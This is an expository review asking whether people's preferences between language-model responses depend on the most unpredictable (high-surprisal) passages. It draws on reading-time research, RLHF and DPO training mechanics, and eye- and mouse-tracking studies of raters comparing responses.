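# Do people's preferences between texts depend on the most unpredictable passages?

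## Surprisal, preference labels and the question

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train the model to predict a huge body of existing text, which produces a base model. Later they train it on human judgments. Raters compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one, and training makes the model more likely to write the kind of response they chose. This stage is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

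A rater judges a whole response, which may run to several hundred words, and the label doesn't show which parts led to the judgment. The rater may have weighed everything or decided on the basis of one odd claim. One proposal from psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language, is that the words a reader could not have predicted carry most of the information in a text, so they may also account for most of the reader's judgment of it. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025) build a training method on this idea in *ConfPO*. They argue that a few improbable tokens carry most of a sentence's information, and that a model's low confidence in a token reliably indicates that the token matters to preference.

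### Measuring unpredictability

The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it had, given everything that came before it:

surprisal(token) = −log₂ p(token | preceding text)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0 bits, and each halving of the probability adds 1 bit. A token with probability 0.9 has a surprisal of 0.15 bits, and one with probability 0.01 has 6.6 bits.

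The false answer "The capital of Australia is Sydney." to the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" has seven tokens, counting the full stop. Suppose a language model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.01 and each of the other six tokens 0.9 (the numbers are invented). Those six together contribute 0.9 bits of surprisal and "Sydney" contributes 6.6, for a total of 7.6. One of the seven tokens therefore accounts for 88% of the surprisal. If the answer had ended in "Canberra", with probability 0.9, the total would have been 1.1 bits. Such a total, or the average per token, is also called negative log-likelihood (NLL).

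Surprisal is unevenly distributed in real text too, at least in the one setting where figures are easy to find. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured entropy, which *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (Katz, 2026) describes as average surprisal, the surprisal to expect at a position before the token is known. Wang and colleagues collected more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba, wrote while working on competition mathematics. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% had an entropy above 0.672. Since the model drew its tokens from those same probabilities, their surprisal must on average follow the same pattern. The pattern may not hold as strongly for everyday chat responses scored by a model that did not write them. Many of the highest-entropy tokens were connectives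 such as "however" and "because", which few raters would give as their reason for liking a response.

Surprisal theory, which goes back to work by Hale and Levy in the 2000s, holds that the effort of reading a word rises with its surprisal. The theory defines surprisal by the reader's own expectations, which nobody can observe, so researchers use a language model's probabilities instead, as *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2026) explains. Much of what follows depends on how well those probabilities match readers' expectations.

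### Spans, prompts and scoring models

Raters probably react to a phrase, a sentence or a claim rather than to single tokens, so the useful unit is the span, a run of consecutive words inside a response. Psycholinguists call this a "region of interest", and according to Kiegeland and colleagues the standard practice is to add up the surprisal of the units inside it. The sum grows with length, so a long, predictable sentence can have a higher total than a short, surprising one. Dividing by the number of tokens corrects for this (*CIG* (2026), a study of conversation, gives both formulas), but the average can also vary with length. *Expect the Unexpected?* (2026), a study of how texts mention people and things, found that longer mentions have lower average surprisal because they contain more function words, such as "of" and "the", which are easy to predict. A high-surprisal span is therefore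 one whose average surprisal is well above that of the rest of the response, and any comparison between spans has to hold their length fixed.

A smaller difficulty is that token boundaries, which depend on frequency in the training text, often don't match the boundaries of the passage an experimenter wants to measure. Giulianelli (2024), in *On the Proper Treatment of Tokenization in Psycholinguistics*, recommends converting the model's token probabilities into probabilities over characters, which gives a surprisal for any stretch of text. This correction should matter most for stretches of a few letters and much less for a whole clause.

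The prompt makes more difference. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) describes two options, scoring a response after its prompt or scoring it alone. In the Australian example, "Australia" is easy to predict once the question has named the country. Without the question, any country could follow "The capital of", and "Australia" might well become the most surprising word in the correct answer. A rater has read the prompt, so the scoring model should have it too, but only the response's tokens should be counted.

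Surprisal also depends on the language model that supplies the probabilities. In *When Context Misleads* (2026), larger GPT models generally gave lower surprisal to the same test words. The gap varies between words. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, review evidence that stronger models give relatively low surprisal to rare words, especially nouns and adjectives. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, traced part of the mismatch with human readers to names of people and places, and suggested that large models have memorised sequences that readers have not. So a sentence full of proper names may count as a high-surprisal span under a small model but not under a large one, even though neither the text nor the rater has changed.

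The scoring model's training history matters for a similar reason. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026), a study of diversity in model output, uses a base model for scoring, partly because RLHF or a similar procedure has already shaped an instruction-tuned model's probabilities. This matters even more in a study of preference, because if the scoring model has learned from raters, a link between its probabilities and raters' choices may only reflect earlier raters' preferences.

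### From choices to a training signal

Preference training usually starts from a model that has been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good example answers and train the base model to imitate the answers. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that the loss is the same as in pretraining, except that it usually skips the prompt tokens. SFT therefore lowers the surprisal of the example answers.

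Developers next collect preference pairs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the common procedure, in which the SFT model produces two answers to a prompt and a rater marks one as preferred. Each record contains the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one. Many interfaces collect finer ratings. Lambert shows a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale without ties. But developers commonly reduce such ratings to a binary label before training a reward model.

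That label is noisy. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days, and they preferred the same response only 68.0% of the time. Agreement was 73.9% when they had first called one response "much" better and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly" better. The sample is small, but a theory of what drives preference can explain at most the stable part of the labels, and that part may be modest for close pairs.

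To turn choices into scores, most methods use the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response a score r and sets the probability that a rater prefers A to B at

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions behind the formula: preferences are transitive, a single number captures them, only the gap between scores matters, and it makes no difference who the rater is. The guide notes that these assumptions often fail in practice. The single-number assumption is the one that matters for finding where in a text a preference comes from, because the score applies to the whole response and can't be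 divided among its parts.

A reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs such a score instead of a next token. The layer usually computes the score from the network's internal state at the last token of the response. Training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where log is the natural logarithm. The loss is 0.31 if the chosen response scores one point higher and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Because the loss has no term for individual words, any textual feature that is more common in chosen responses across many thousands of pairs will tend to raise the score, even if it isn't why raters chose them. Developers then train the policy, the model they intend to release, to write responses that score well, with a penalty for drifting away from a frozen copy called the reference model.

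Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without the separate reward model. It takes the policy's own probabilities as the source of the score:

r(response) = β × (log-probability under the policy − log-probability under the reference model)

Here β sets how strongly training holds the policy to the reference model. If the policy started as a copy of the reference model, the score is β times the drop in the response's total surprisal since training began. DPO puts these scores into the Bradley-Terry loss, so the loss is lower when the chosen response's surprisal has fallen more than the rejected one's. The total surprisal weights all tokens equally, although they differ considerably in how strongly they affect the updates to the model's parameters.

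### Four questions in one

"Do preferences depend on the most unpredictable passages?" can mean several things, and evidence for one reading is often poor evidence for the others. It could be about whether raters look longer at unpredictable spans (attention), or whether their choices depend on those spans more than on other spans of the same length (dependence). If choices do depend more on them, raters might be rewarding unpredictable spans or penalising them (direction). A further question is whether training passes the dependence on to the model (transfer).

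The Australian example is enough to distinguish these. If a rater prefers "The capital of Australia is Canberra" to "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the choice must rest on the last word, because nothing else differs. Under the probabilities given earlier, "Sydney" is the unpredictable ending, so the result looks like a penalty on surprisal. But a weaker model, whose training data had "Sydney" near "Australia" far more often, might give "Sydney" a probability of 0.5 and "Canberra" 0.05. "Canberra" then has a surprisal of 4.3 bits and "Sydney" 1.0, so the same result looks like a reward for surprisal. The rater chose "Canberra" because it is true, whichever model scores the pair.

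An unexpected word can also hold a rater's attention whether the rater then rejects it or chooses it. A rater who knows the capital may pass over "Canberra", stop at "Sydney" and reject it. Someone who half remembers Sydney may stop at "Canberra", look it up and then choose it. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which adds raters' reading behaviour to preference labels, shows a similar case in real data. In a pair of responses about flavourings for beef patties, attention concentrates on a strange remark about mayonnaise as a weapon, and the response containing that remark won.

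The label "Canberra chosen, Sydney rejected" fits several rules. The reward model might learn to favour true statements, less famous cities, or whichever ending is more probable. Only the other pairs in the data can distinguish these rules, and they may not. Raters could rely heavily on surprising words while the model learned nothing more general than facts about capitals. Conversely, training might affect improbable tokens most because of how its arithmetic works, whatever the raters had been looking at.

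The illustration in Yoon and colleagues has the same ambiguity. Its prompt asks for five numbers to be sorted in descending order and for the first number in the result, which is 99. The rejected response gives 1, and that "1" is among the tokens with below-average probability. So are some tokens in the correct response, and perhaps the first digit of a "22". Low probability marks the places where an answer could easily have gone another way, but it doesn't show which of them influenced the rater.

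### An experiment on dependence

Whether preferences depend on the most unpredictable passages is a causal question, so correlations cannot settle it. These passages tend to contain a text's names, figures and claims, which raters would care about even if they were predictable. Researchers would need to change the passages and test whether raters' choices change too. No published study appears to have done this.

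Researchers could start with preference pairs that already have labels. They would measure the surprisal of the responses with a named base model, prompt included, and preferably again with a second model of a different size. In one response of each pair, they would mark a high-surprisal span and a low-surprisal span with the same number of words and roughly the same position in the text, then write an edit for each. The two edits should change the meaning by the same amount, which a separate panel can judge by comparing the original and edited passages without knowing the study's purpose. The researchers would then randomly assign each pair to one of three versions (high-surprisal span edited, low-surprisal span edited, nothing edited) and have new raters choose between the responses. The outcome is how often the raters' choices differ from the original labels.

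If edits to high-surprisal spans reverse more choices than equally large edits to low-surprisal spans, preferences depend more on the unpredictable passages. If both kinds of edit reverse equally many choices, surprisal matters only because unpredictable passages usually contain more content. Judging the unedited version a second time gives the baseline, since a good share of choices would change even without edits.

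Such a study could most easily go wrong in matching the size of the meaning change. Words are often predictable because the context has already determined them, so changing one tends to produce bad grammar or a contradiction, and raters will mark down either. The low-surprisal spans would therefore have to carry real content, such as a well-known fact or a detail repeated from the prompt. Replacing an unexpected claim with a commonplace one also changes both the meaning and the surprisal, so some edits to high-surprisal spans should substitute another unexpected claim, and others an expected one. Comparing the two groups would give some evidence on direction.

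The study would need to be large. The nearest precedent for the likely effect size is *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), in which people chose between variants of a text with more or fewer of the kind of words that preference training seems to promote. Over 4,038 judgments, they chose the variants with more such words 52.4% of the time. The researchers did not select the words by surprisal, so the figure is only a guide to scale. If 32% of choices changed after one kind of edit and 37% after the other, detecting that difference with the conventional 80% power would take about 1,400 independent judgments for each kind of edit. Detecting a difference of 2.4 points, the same as the word study's distance from an even split, would take around 6,000 for each.

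## What reading times show about unpredictable words

Researchers have tested surprisal far more often on readers than on raters. In the usual experiment, people read news articles or stories while a camera tracks their eyes, or they press a button to uncover one word at a time. The researchers check whether words with higher surprisal take longer to read. These readers weren't choosing between two responses, so the results can only show whether unpredictable words take more effort in ordinary reading, and how much more.

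### Why an unpredictable word should take longer

In 2001 Hale linked reading times to probabilities from a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Levy (2007) proposed a reason for the link in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*. A reader partway through a sentence has many possible interpretations in mind, some more probable than others. Each new word rules out some interpretations, and the reader shifts their probability to the rest. Levy assumes that the effort of reading the word is the size of this shift, and shows that the size of the shift equals the word's surprisal.

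The proof is short. Smith and Levy (2013), in *The effect of word predictability on reading time is logarithmic*, use the opening "The children went outside to", which people nearly always continue with "play". Suppose "play" has a probability of 0.9 and "vote" one of 0.001. Reading "play" eliminates interpretations worth 0.1 in total, so the probability of each surviving interpretation rises by a factor of 1/0.9. Reading "vote" eliminates nearly everything, and each survivor becomes 1,000 times as probable. The standard measure of such a shift, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, averages the logarithm of this factor over the surviving interpretations t. Because the factor is the same for all of them, the average is just its logarithm:

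Σ p(t | context, word) × log₂ [p(t | context, word) / p(t | context)] = log₂ [1 / p(word | context)]

That gives 0.15 bits for "play" and 10 bits for "vote". The argument assumes that each interpretation includes all the words of the complete sentence, so it either contains the new word or doesn't.

The interpretations in the equation could be grammatical trees or imagined scenes, because the result depends only on the probability of the word. Psycholinguists call this the "causal bottleneck", meaning that grammar, topic and general knowledge affect reading time only by making the next word more or less probable. The theory also leaves open how the brain carries out the update and how long one bit should take, which only experiments can determine.

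### The size of the effect

Smith and Levy used data from two sets of readers. For the Dundee corpus, an eye-tracker had recorded ten people as they each read about 51,500 words of British newspaper text. Another 35 people, all students, read passages of American English by pressing a button for each word. Smith and Levy computed surprisal with a trigram model, which predicts a word mainly from the two words before it. They controlled for word length and frequency, because long and rare words take longer to read anyway. Reading time rose steadily with surprisal, from words that were almost certain to words with a probability of one in a million. Nine of the ten Dundee readers showed the effect individually.

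In an earlier test, each additional bit of surprisal added 3.75 milliseconds to the time readers spent on a word, according to Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) in *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages*. They ran a similar test on 11 languages from five families, including Korean, Turkish, Finnish and Hebrew. Between 29 and 54 native speakers of each language read versions of the same 12 encyclopedia-style articles. In every language, each additional bit added between 2 and 4 milliseconds.

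Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*, pooled more than 2.2 million reading times from six English datasets. They computed surprisal with five language models, ranging from simple word counts to GPT-3. Surprisal from every model improved predictions of reading times held back from the analysis. The basic claim of surprisal theory, that less predictable words take longer to read, is among the most secure findings in this field.

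But the effect of surprisal on reading time is small. *Lower Perplexity is Not Always Human-Like* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues, 2021) reports that readers of the Dundee corpus spent an average of 227 ms on a word. At that rate, the six words of the false answer "The capital of Australia is Sydney" would take about 1.4 seconds to read. "Sydney" has 6.6 bits of surprisal, which at 3.75 ms per bit would add 25 ms. So although "Sydney" carries 88% of the sentence's surprisal, that surprisal would add less than 2% to the reading time. A rater who stops at "Sydney" to wonder whether it is true will pause for much longer than 25 ms, but surprisal theory was not meant to explain that pause.

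The delay also spreads to later words. In Smith and Levy's eye-tracking data, it began on the unpredictable word and continued on the next one. When readers pressed a button for each word, it began only on the next word and lasted for three words. The total delay was nearly the same under both methods. Tracing slow reading to its cause therefore requires looking at spans of several words, and a high-surprisal word just before a span can also slow the reading of that span.

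### Linear in what?

The longest-running dispute in this literature is over how reading time depends on a word's probability. Brothers and Kuperberg (2021), in *Word predictability effects are linear, not logarithmic*, argued that reading time falls linearly as probability rises. Surprisal theory holds that reading time increases in proportion to surprisal, the negative logarithm of probability. *Prediction in reading*, a review, explains that on the logarithmic view, a rise in probability from 0.05 to 0.1 should help a reader as much as a rise from 0.5 to 1. Other researchers have proposed that reading time increases more than proportionally with surprisal, which would make very unpredictable words even harder than surprisal theory predicts.

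The table shows how much these proposals differ. The figures are invented, and each column is scaled so that a word with a probability of 0.0001 adds 50 ms to reading time. The last column uses the square of surprisal as an example of a steeper curve.

| Probability of the word | Surprisal (bits) | Delay if linear in probability (ms) | Delay if linear in surprisal (ms) | Delay if it grows with surprisal squared (ms) |
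|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 25 | 4 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 45 | 12.5 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 49.5 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 0.001 | 10.0 | 50 | 37.5 | 28 |
| 0.0001 | 13.3 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

How much of a reader's extra effort goes to the least predictable words depends on the curve. In the Australian sentence, "Sydney" would account for 62% of the extra effort if effort were linear in probability, 88% if it were linear in surprisal and over 99% if it grew with the square of surprisal. The steeper the curve, the stronger the argument that a few improbable tokens dominate a reader's experience.

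The curve is also evidence about how readers process words. In Smith and Levy's data, the difference in reading time between probabilities of one in a million and one in 100,000 was as large as the difference between one in 100 and one in 10. These data rule out the possibility that readers simply guess the next word and lose a fixed amount of time whenever they are wrong. Their average delay would then be the fixed loss times (1 − p), which is linear in probability, so the first difference would be far smaller than the second. Readers can hardly have been guessing such improbable words one at a time.

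Smith and Levy suggest instead that people process a word in small fragments, each at a speed that depends on how predictable the fragment is. Multiplying the fragments' probabilities gives the probability of the word, and adding their times gives its reading time. If a word with a probability of 0.01 consists of two fragments with a probability of 0.1 each, its 6.6 bits are the sum of 3.3 and 3.3. Only a logarithm turns products into sums like this. Smith and Levy prove that, with enough fragments, almost any relation between a fragment's predictability and its processing time produces a nearly logarithmic curve for whole words. If they are right, we can learn rather little from the regular curve about how people process the fragments.

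The evidence now favours a delay that is linear in surprisal, and so logarithmic in probability. Brothers and Kuperberg's experiment was large and well controlled, but they took their probabilities from a cloze task, in which people read the start of a sentence and supply the next word. Distinguishing a probability of 0.001 from one of 0.0001 this way would take an enormous number of participants, and the rival curves differ most in that range. When Shain and colleagues reanalysed the data with probabilities from GPT-2, the logarithmic curve fitted better. Buggy, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Predictability Effects in Natural Reading are Logarithmic*, then gave the same sentences to new readers in an eye-tracking experiment and also found a logarithmic effect.

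The evidence against a steeper curve is less clear. Shain and colleagues compared several powers of surprisal, from the square root to the square, and plain surprisal did best overall. A slightly steeper curve did better on one of the six datasets, and steeper curves also did better when the surprisal came from the larger models GPT-J and GPT-3. The researchers give little weight to the result from the larger models, because these fitted reading times worse than GPT-2 did, and GPT-3 may have had the test passages in its training data. A broad range of curves also performed almost equally well. It's therefore safe to reject the guessing account and the square, but not a curve that bends slightly upwards.

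If effort is linear in surprisal, the expected delay over a span is its total surprisal times a constant, however the span is divided. If the relation is curved, the total delay depends on how researchers divide the text. Linearity therefore makes the mismatch between words and tokens less of a problem. Wilcox and colleagues, for example, get a word's surprisal by adding up the surprisal of its tokens. Researchers still have to decide where a span begins and ends, and Kiegeland and colleagues want them to state that choice explicitly.

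### Which model comes closest to readers

A better language model doesn't necessarily predict reading times better. GPT-3 has over 1,000 times as many parameters as the smallest GPT-2, yet Shain and colleagues found that the smaller model's surprisal predicted reading times better. In *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times in Information Seeking*, Gruteke Klein, Meiri and colleagues (2024) tested 30 models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and surprisal from Pythia-70m, one of the smallest, fit best. Both results agree with Oh and Schuler's finding that surprisal from larger models fits reading times worse.

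Among small models, by contrast, those that predict text better also predict reading times better, at least in English. Kuribayashi and colleagues trained 111 small models for each of two languages, English and Japanese, and measured how well each model predicted text and how well its surprisal predicted reading times. In English, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.87. In Japanese, the two improved together only among the models that were worse at predicting text. Among the better ones, models that predicted text more accurately predicted reading times less well. So there may be a point beyond which getting better at predicting text makes a model less like a reader, and that point may depend on the language.

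Researchers disagree about whether larger models predict reading times worse. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) cites recent work in which larger models predicted eye movements and reading times better. It also reports that larger models come closer to the words people supply in a cloze task, though even the best models give those words too little probability. This disagreement is one more reason to use two scoring models of different sizes in a study of preference, and to distrust any result that appears with only one.

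Nearly all of this evidence comes from base models, and there is no reason to expect instruction tuning or preference training to bring a model's probabilities closer to what a reader expects. Contamination is another worry, because if GPT-3's surprisal is too low for passages it saw in training, a recent model's surprisal could also be too low for responses from a public preference dataset.

Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) make a more basic objection in *surprisal is Not a Theory*. They argue that researchers have drifted from explaining how people understand sentences to searching for the model whose surprisal fits best. Different models compute their probabilities in different ways, so a good fit doesn't reveal what readers are doing. To show this, they compared three small models with cloze responses to 3,085 sentences. The probabilities from Pythia and GPT-2 correlated at 0.92,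 but no model's correlation with the human responses was above 0.46.

The objection to the theory is fair, but a study of preference mainly needs a usable measure. For that purpose, it matters more that the models agreed with people least on words that few people had supplied, which are the high-surprisal words. Part of the disagreement must come from the human data, since a word that one person in a hundred would choose may appear there once or not at all. In the one dataset where Shain and colleagues could compare the two, GPT-2's surprisal predicted reading times at least as well as the cloze responses did. So a scoring model can probably separate predictable from unpredictable spans, but its ranking of the most unpredictable ones is less reliable.

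### Reading for an answer, and reading twice

A rater reads to find out which response is better, and often rereads the text. Most reading experiments involve neither a particular purpose nor rereading, but Gruteke Klein and colleagues studied both. In their experiment, 360 native English speakers read newspaper articles one paragraph at a time and answered a question after each paragraph. Half of the participants saw the question before the paragraph. Everyone read ten articles and then reread two of them with new questions.

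Reading time still rose roughly linearly with surprisal in every condition, but the effect was smaller when readers had a question in mind and smaller again on a second reading. Surprisal also explained less of the variation in reading times. The researchers suggest one reason is that people may skim a passage because it is irrelevant to their goal, even if it isn't easy. This should apply to raters too. Someone checking whether a recipe is safe for a person with a nut allergy will read the ingredients slowly, however predictable they are, and skim an unusual anecdote about the cook's grandmother.

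Divided attention also seems to weaken the effect. In *Executive resources shape the impact of language predictability across the adult lifespan*, 175 people read articles word by word, and predictability made less difference to their reading times when they also had to keep track of the colour of the letters. The effect may likewise be weaker for raters who have to keep a list of grading criteria in mind.

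Gruteke Klein and colleagues also tried giving the language model the same context the reader had. For people who had seen the question first, they added the question to the model's context, but the fit to reading times didn't improve. For people rereading a paragraph, they gave the model the paragraph twice. The model then predicted the second copy almost perfectly, so surprisal fell to nearly zero and no longer predicted reading times. People don't remember text that well, and they still slowed down on words that had been unpredictable the first time. The result was the same for models as large as Llama 70B and for an instruction-tuned version of Mistral.

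The same problem arises in computing surprisal for preference pairs. Two responses to one prompt usually share facts and phrases, and a rater normally reads one before the other. If the scoring model has the first response in its context when it scores the second, the shared phrases will look far more predictable than they are to the rater, so it is safer to score each response after the prompt alone. Adding the comprehension question did not improve the fit, but that is not a strong reason to leave out the prompt, because the question reveals little about the wording of a news article, whereas a prompt largely determines what the response will be about. The model may still use the prompt differently from a rater.

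*Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues, 2026), a larger study from the same group, compares texts instead of single words. In it, 638 adults read news paragraphs in either the original or a simplified version. Simplifying the text saved native speakers 12 ms per word and second-language readers 32 ms. Surprisal tended to predict the gain in reading ease better than traditional readability formulas or readability ratings from leading language models, including when people read with a question in mind. But the simplified versions averaged only 0.24 bits less surprisal per word, which at 4 ms per bit would save about 1 ms. The study counted time spent rereading words, so the true rate may be higher than 4 ms per bit, but much of the gain probably came from things that accompany lower surprisal, such as shorter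 and more common words.

### When readers expect something unexpected

In the results so far, less predictable words have always taken more effort to read. *Unpredictable But Expected* (Liu, Oh and Demberg, 2026) discusses cases where this relation reverses, drawing on four reading experiments by Rohde and colleagues and by Jiang and Filik. In one of them, participants read that Mary is either a boring or a surprising person, and then that she was digging a hole with either a shovel or a fork. "Shovel" is the predictable word in both contexts. But after reading that Mary is surprising, participants had an easier time with "fork", because the description had led them to expect something worth mentioning and digging with a shovel is ordinary.

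The human evidence has limits. In most experiments, the effect appeared at the end of the sentence rather than on the word "fork", perhaps because readers wait to see whether something more surprising will follow. It appeared on the word itself only when the grammar showed where the new information would come, as in "What she was digging the hole with was". The unpredictable word had an advantage in every experiment, but the advantage wasn't always statistically significant.

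Liu and colleagues then computed surprisal for the same kinds of sentences with nine language models. Announcing a surprising person made the fork more probable, but the typical word remained more probable than the unusual one for all nine models and in all four kinds of context. This is because a surprising person might dig with a fork, a shoe, a saucepan or many other things, and the probability of "something odd" is divided among all of them. A reader can fully expect an odd object without expecting any particular one. Instruction tuning often made the models more responsive to the announcement, but never enough to make the unusual word more probable than the typical one.

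Many prompts similarly prepare the rater for something unpredictable, such as a joke, an unusual name for a cat or a fact they haven't heard before. The best part of a good answer will then have high surprisal under any scoring model, but the rater may find a predictable answer harder to make sense of. Smith and Levy also point out that writers avoid stating what is obvious from the context, so an obvious statement can be improbable and still easy to understand. High surprisal therefore doesn't show whether a span is a fresh idea or a remark so banal that most writers would have left it out.

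### From effort to judgment

Reading times don't show that unpredictable words decide whether a reader likes a text, even though those words take more effort and effort is a sign of attention. They measure what happens within a fraction of a second as the eyes pass over a word, while a preference is a judgment people make after reading everything. Shain and colleagues compared their results with earlier work, in which the best evidence for a steeper curve had come from people's judgments of how acceptable sentences were, with weaker support from reading times. They describe the relation between reading times and acceptability judgments as poorly understood.

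Reading time can overestimate or underestimate how much a passage influences a rater's preference. An unfamiliar surname slows a reader down but usually has no bearing on whether the answer is good. A stock phrase such as "Great question!" takes almost no time to read but may irritate a rater enough that the response loses the comparison. Some responses lose because they omit something, such as a warning the user needed, and reading times can't measure the effect of an omission.

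A rater can slow down at a word and reject the response because of that word without the slowdown contributing to the rejection. Suppose the response about Australia's capital had begun with a few lines about the country's largest city, its harbour and its opera house. "Sydney" would then be much easier to predict and the rater would read it faster, but a rater who knows the capital would still reject the answer.

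## What raters look at while they choose

Three research groups have recorded people's reading while they compared model responses and picked the better one. Raters who label preference data do the same task, so these recordings are better evidence of where raters' attention goes than recordings of newspaper readers. The results show which parts of a response people read and how their reading relates to their choices. They don't show whether people linger on unpredictable words, because none of the groups computed surprisal. All three have released their data, so a further analysis could test this.

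### Recording a rater

For *Tracing How Annotators Think*, 300 native English speakers each compared ten pairs of responses on a website. The 1,000 pairs came from the helpfulness part of a preference dataset by Anthropic, and three people judged each pair. The responses averaged about 136 words. The website showed the prompt and both responses together but blurred the text. Participants had to move the mouse over a passage to read it, and the website logged how long the cursor stayed on each word. The researchers call the resulting dataset PreferRead.

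This method uses the cursor's position to estimate where someone is looking. *Mouse Tracking for Reading (MoTR)* (2024), which introduced it, reports that its reading times correlate well with eye-tracking times for the same English texts and rise linearly with surprisal. But the cursor is only a rough guide. Oğuz, Ding and colleagues (2025) point out in *Using MoTR to Probe Agreement Processing in Russian* that if the legible window is several words wide, people may be reading a different word from the one under the cursor. Readers also alternate between stopping on single words and sweeping smoothly along the line. Using the mouse also slows people down, which was the main complaint in a pilot for PreferRead.

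Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) tracked the eye movements of 24 people in a laboratory for *OASST-ETC Dataset*. All the participants had at least a master's degree from a university that taught in English. The researchers took 360 prompts from OpenAssistant Conversations, a public collection of dialogues that volunteers had written and ranked. For each prompt, they picked the two responses furthest apart in the volunteers' ranking. Participants read and rated each response in turn, then chose between them. The responses had to fit on one screen and averaged only 58 words.

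*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) draws on data from crowd workers recorded through their own webcams, 59 of whom were kept in the dataset. The workers chose a topic they wanted to know more about and asked at least three questions. In about half the tasks they compared two models' answers side by side, and in the others they judged a single model's answers one by one. About ten times a second, the website logged the position of the mouse and an estimate of where the person was looking. This dataset, IFLLM, comes closest to ordinary use, because people were reading answers to their own questions. Its gaze data are also the least precise. The PreferRead researchers had decided against webcams because webcams capture the small eye movements of reading poorly.

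### How much of a response raters read

Raters often don't finish a response. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, participants rarely skipped words at the beginning of a response but skipped more as it went on. They skipped an average of 21.7 words in the response they rejected and 15.6 in the one they chose. The only word they tended to skip at the beginning was the label "Assistant:", which is completely predictable because it opens every response.

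The researchers suggest that raters often recognise the worse response early and stop reading it. That is plausible, but raters could also reject a response because they stopped reading it. Someone who gives up on a rambling response may never reach the useful answer at its end. In either case, a surprising claim near the end of a response is less likely to affect the choice than the same claim near the beginning. Truncation experiments test this more directly by cutting off the end of a response and checking whether the verdict changes.

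Chang and colleagues also found that attention concentrates on the early part of a response. People read short responses quickly to the end and then went back over them. With longer responses, they spent more of their time near the beginning and moved forward slowly. These are averages, though. Some people read steadily to the end, some turned back partway, and some barely read the response at all.

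Screen layout also affected where people looked. When two responses appeared side by side, people looked most at the opening words of the right-hand one. In the left-hand one, they looked most at the end of the first line and the start of the next few. Part of this pattern may come from a bias towards the centre of the screen, where left-hand lines end and right-hand lines begin, either in people's eye movements or in the webcam's estimates. If the pattern is real, the same phrase can get more or less attention depending on which side it appears on, regardless of its surprisal.

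Raters also reread. *Tracing How Annotators Think* reports that in 54% of PreferRead trials, the participant left the prompt or a response and later returned to it for at least a second. They returned to the response they eventually chose in 38.4% of cases, to the rejected one in 25.4% and to the prompt in 26.1%. Of those who reread anything, 74% finished on the response they chose. The researchers think these people were making a final check before submitting their answer. If so, much of the time spent on the chosen response comes after the decision and can't have influenced it.

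Participants reread no more often when the two responses were similar in meaning, and raters who agreed with each other reread more, so rereading is not a simple sign of a hard choice. Participants went back and forth between the two responses in about 18% of cases, and raters who disagreed did so more often. Raters often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.25. Participants' choices matched the labels in Anthropic's dataset 59% of the time, close to the 63% agreement with raters that Anthropic's researchers had reported.

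### Slower reading of rejected responses

In PreferRead, raters gave more attention to the chosen response. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues' participants spent more time per word on rejected responses, which looks like the opposite result. The difference was small (d = 0.20). The participants' eyes also stopped more often on the rejected responses, and their first stop on a word lasted longer. Word length can't explain this, because the chosen responses had longer words on average, and longer words took more time to read. But the chosen responses also had more words, and people may skim a longer text, which would lower their time per word.

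The labels are a bigger problem for interpreting the result. "Chosen" and "rejected" are the original labels from OpenAssistant Conversations, which combine the rankings of at least three volunteers, rather than the choices of the 24 people in the laboratory. The researchers kept the original labels because developers would train on them. The participants' own choices matched these labels in only 58% of trials, so in about two trials out of five, the reader preferred the "rejected" response.

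The slower reading therefore probably has little to do with the reader's own decision. Suppose people slow down on whichever response they are going to reject, and nothing else differs between the two. The slowdown would then fall on the "rejected" response in 58% of trials and on the "chosen" one in the other 42%, so averaging over all trials would leave only 16% of the true difference. For a d of 0.20 to remain, the true d would have to be around 1.25, which is implausibly large for an effect on reading times. More likely, something in the "rejected" texts made them slower to read for everyone.

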